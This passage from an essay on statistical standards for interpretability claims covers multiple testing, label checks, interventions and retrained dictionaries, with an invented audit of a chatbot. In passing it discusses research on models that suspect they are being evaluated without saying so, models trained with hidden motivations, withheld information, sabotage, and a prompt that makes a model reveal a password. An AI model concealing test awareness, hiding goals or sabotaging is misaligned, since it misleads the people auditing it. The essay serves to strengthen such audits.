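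The paper honestly describes its excerpts as "curated" and presents the case studies as a way to familiarise readers with the method. Under the standard proposed here, a report would also state how many transcripts the researchers examined and how they chose the ones shown.

The paper's main measurement is more systematic. To find out how often the model suspected a test without saying so, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any token's description referred to an evaluation. Because one description is enough, if 1 in 1,000 were wrongly flagged, about 5 per cent of transcripts with no such suspicion would be counted.

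Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary. They checked it on 50 ordinary coding sessions, and it flagged 2. They treat this as an approximate noise level and report that 10 of 16 evaluations exceeded 5 per cent. With only 50 sessions, the true noise level could be as high as 14 per cent, so evaluations just above 5 per cent are weak evidence. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a clearer contrast between 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark and less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

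The researchers also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several differences were within the noise. They conclude that the measure is suitable for comparing conditions but not for estimating how strongly the model believes it is being tested. The five levels are meant to encourage this kind of limit on wording.

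### An invented audit, from search to claim

Suppose an auditor examines a chatbot with a dictionary of 20,000 latents for one layer. One pair of latents links "hospital equipment" with "withheld information". The table follows that pair through the audit.

| Stage | Pairs left | Claim allowed about this pair | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 199,990,000 | None | – |
| Filters fixed in advance | 30,000,000 | None | – |
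| Correction for multiple tests | 400 | "This is one of 400 candidates. We have not checked the labels." | 1 |
| Label checks | 160 | "In these documents, the two latents are active together more often than the mix of sources predicts." | 2 |
| New documents | 90 | "The association recurs in documents from new sources." | 3 |
| Intervention | 12 | "In this dictionary, switching off the first latent weakens the second more than in matched random pairs." | 3, with causal evidence |
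| Retrained dictionary | 9 | "In this model, switching off 'hospital equipment' weakens 'withheld information' on prompts of this kind." | 4 |

The filters remove rare latents and pairs with related labels. The auditor then applies Benjamini–Hochberg with a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, so about 20 of the 400 links should be due to chance. This pair has a p-value of $10^{-10}$, which is also below the Bonferroni threshold for 30 million tests ($1.7 \times 10^{-9}$), so it can reach level 2 on its own once its labels are confirmed. Links that pass only Benjamini–Hochberg remain leads until the next test.

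The label checks remove 240 links but probably few of the 20 coincidences, because a chance link usually joins concepts that really are unrelated. If all 20 survive, they make up 12.5 per cent of the remaining 160 links, so the auditor can no longer quote a rate of 5 per cent.

The test on new documents uses a Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0003, which almost no coincidence will pass. Seventy links fail, but chance would explain only about 20 of those failures. The other 50 or so links may have depended on the original websites, or the new set may have been too small to detect them. The report should say how many of the 70 the new data rule out and how many remain undecided.

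For the intervention, the auditor switches off the first latent and measures a counterpart of the second in a later layer. With 90 links, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.00056, so each link's effect has to exceed those of all 1,799 of its matched random pairs. The 78 links that fail are still confirmed associations. The auditor can report that their effects did not exceed the controls, but can't conclude that the model doesn't connect the concepts, because a redundant pathway could hide the effect.

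Three of the last 12 links do not reappear in the retrained dictionary. In two of them, one of the latents has no counterpart, so the result is inconclusive. In the third, both latents recur but the effect does not, which is evidence against a link in the model. The auditor reports the two kinds of failure separately.

To claim that the chatbot withholds information about hospital equipment, the auditor would have to ask it questions on the subject and check what the answers leave out, because even the nine level 4 links are not yet evidence about its answers. The summary of the audit could read: "We tested 30 million pairs of latents with unrelated labels and found nine causal links in one model." Anyone who later cites one of the nine links should also report that the audit tested 30 million pairs.

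### Objections

Researchers may worry that a standard would discourage exploration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework, and Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist isn't meant to raise barriers to publication. Level 1 requires researchers only to report the size of the search and say that the link is untested. Anthropic's interpretability team similarly asks readers of the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper.

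Lan and colleagues respond to the complaint that standards are restrictive by proposing only minimal requirements, which the community can remove if they prove arbitrary. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and Lin and Liu likewise warn of empty boilerplate. Reporting numbers helps, because "we searched 30 million pairs" is harder to write without doing the work than "we considered alternative explanations".

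One demonstrated case needs no correction for multiple testing. If switching off a latent changes a model's answer to one prompt, it does so however many latents the researcher tried first. For some safety claims, one case is enough. For example, one prompt that makes a model reveal a password proves that the model can reveal it.

The size of the search still affects how to interpret the case. A researcher who switches off 10,000 latents in turn will find one with the largest effect, whatever the latents represent. The researcher can write "on this prompt, this latent had the largest effect of the 10,000 we tried". Claims about other prompts, or about the concept in the label, need the tests for level 4.

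Most of the checks are cheap. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several nulls need at most one extra run of the model per input, and that researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already stored. At the prices per latent that Parkhamchuk and Payne reported, writing two new labels for each of the 800 latents in the invented audit's 400 links would cost roughly 620 to 2,720 US dollars. Retraining a dictionary costs more, but only 12 links reach that stage, and one new dictionary is enough for all of them. A researcher who can't afford the retraining can stop at level 3 and word the claim accordingly.

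Some researchers would rather judge interpretability by its usefulness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from a team at Google DeepMind, favours measuring progress on practical tasks that stand in for a larger goal. There is evidence of this kind for Anthropic's autoencoders, from a test in which an AI agent investigated a model trained to have a hidden motivation. Without access to the training data, the agent found the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the autoencoders and in less than 3 per cent without them.

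If the claim is that a tool helps auditors, this test is the right one and the five levels are unnecessary, but it doesn't show that any particular description or link is correct. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic approach but warns that a stand-in task tracks the real goal less well as researchers optimise for the task. Joshi and colleagues say that success on such a task carries over to other settings only if it depends on something that also holds there. They cite sparse-autoencoder classifiers that failed when the data changed.

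### When a miss is costly

The most serious objection to strict thresholds is that they could hide a real danger. Missing a link in a safety audit could mean releasing a harmful model, whereas in ordinary research it delays a discovery.

The auditor can respond by following up weaker leads. Let $P$ be the probability that a lead is real, $C_{\mathrm{check}}$ the cost of checking it and $C_{\mathrm{miss}}$ the cost of ignoring a real one. If the check would reliably reveal the danger, it is worthwhile when

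$$P > \frac{C_{\mathrm{check}}}{C_{\mathrm{miss}}}$$

If checking a suspected link costs $100 and missing a real one would cost $200, the auditor should check the link only if it is more likely than not to be real. If missing it would cost $1 million, a probability of 1 in 10,000 is enough to justify the check.

Suppose the auditor in the invented audit raises the false discovery rate from 5 to 50 per cent, and the list grows from 400 links to 900. About 450 of these would be due to chance, compared with 20 before, but real links would rise from about 380 to 450. Checking the extra 500 links would cost 50,000 dollars, or about 700 dollars for each additional real link. That might be too much to spend in a study of how models represent poetry, but it would be worthwhile if a few of those links could reveal sabotage.

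The looser threshold doesn't make any of the links more certain, so the wording stays the same. A link that passed only the looser screen is a lead, and the developer should report that about half of the list is probably due to chance. The developer can still take strong action because of a lead. For example, "We have delayed the release while we test an unconfirmed link" explains the delay without exaggerating the evidence.

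The auditor should also consider how harmful a miss would be when deciding how to treat a failed test. If a dangerous lead fails to replicate in a small set of documents, the auditor should test it on a larger set before dropping it. An empty list doesn't show that a model is safe. The auditor can plant some known links, count how many the search recovers, and write: "We found no links of this kind among latents active in at least 20 documents. The search recovered 45 of 50 links that we planted."
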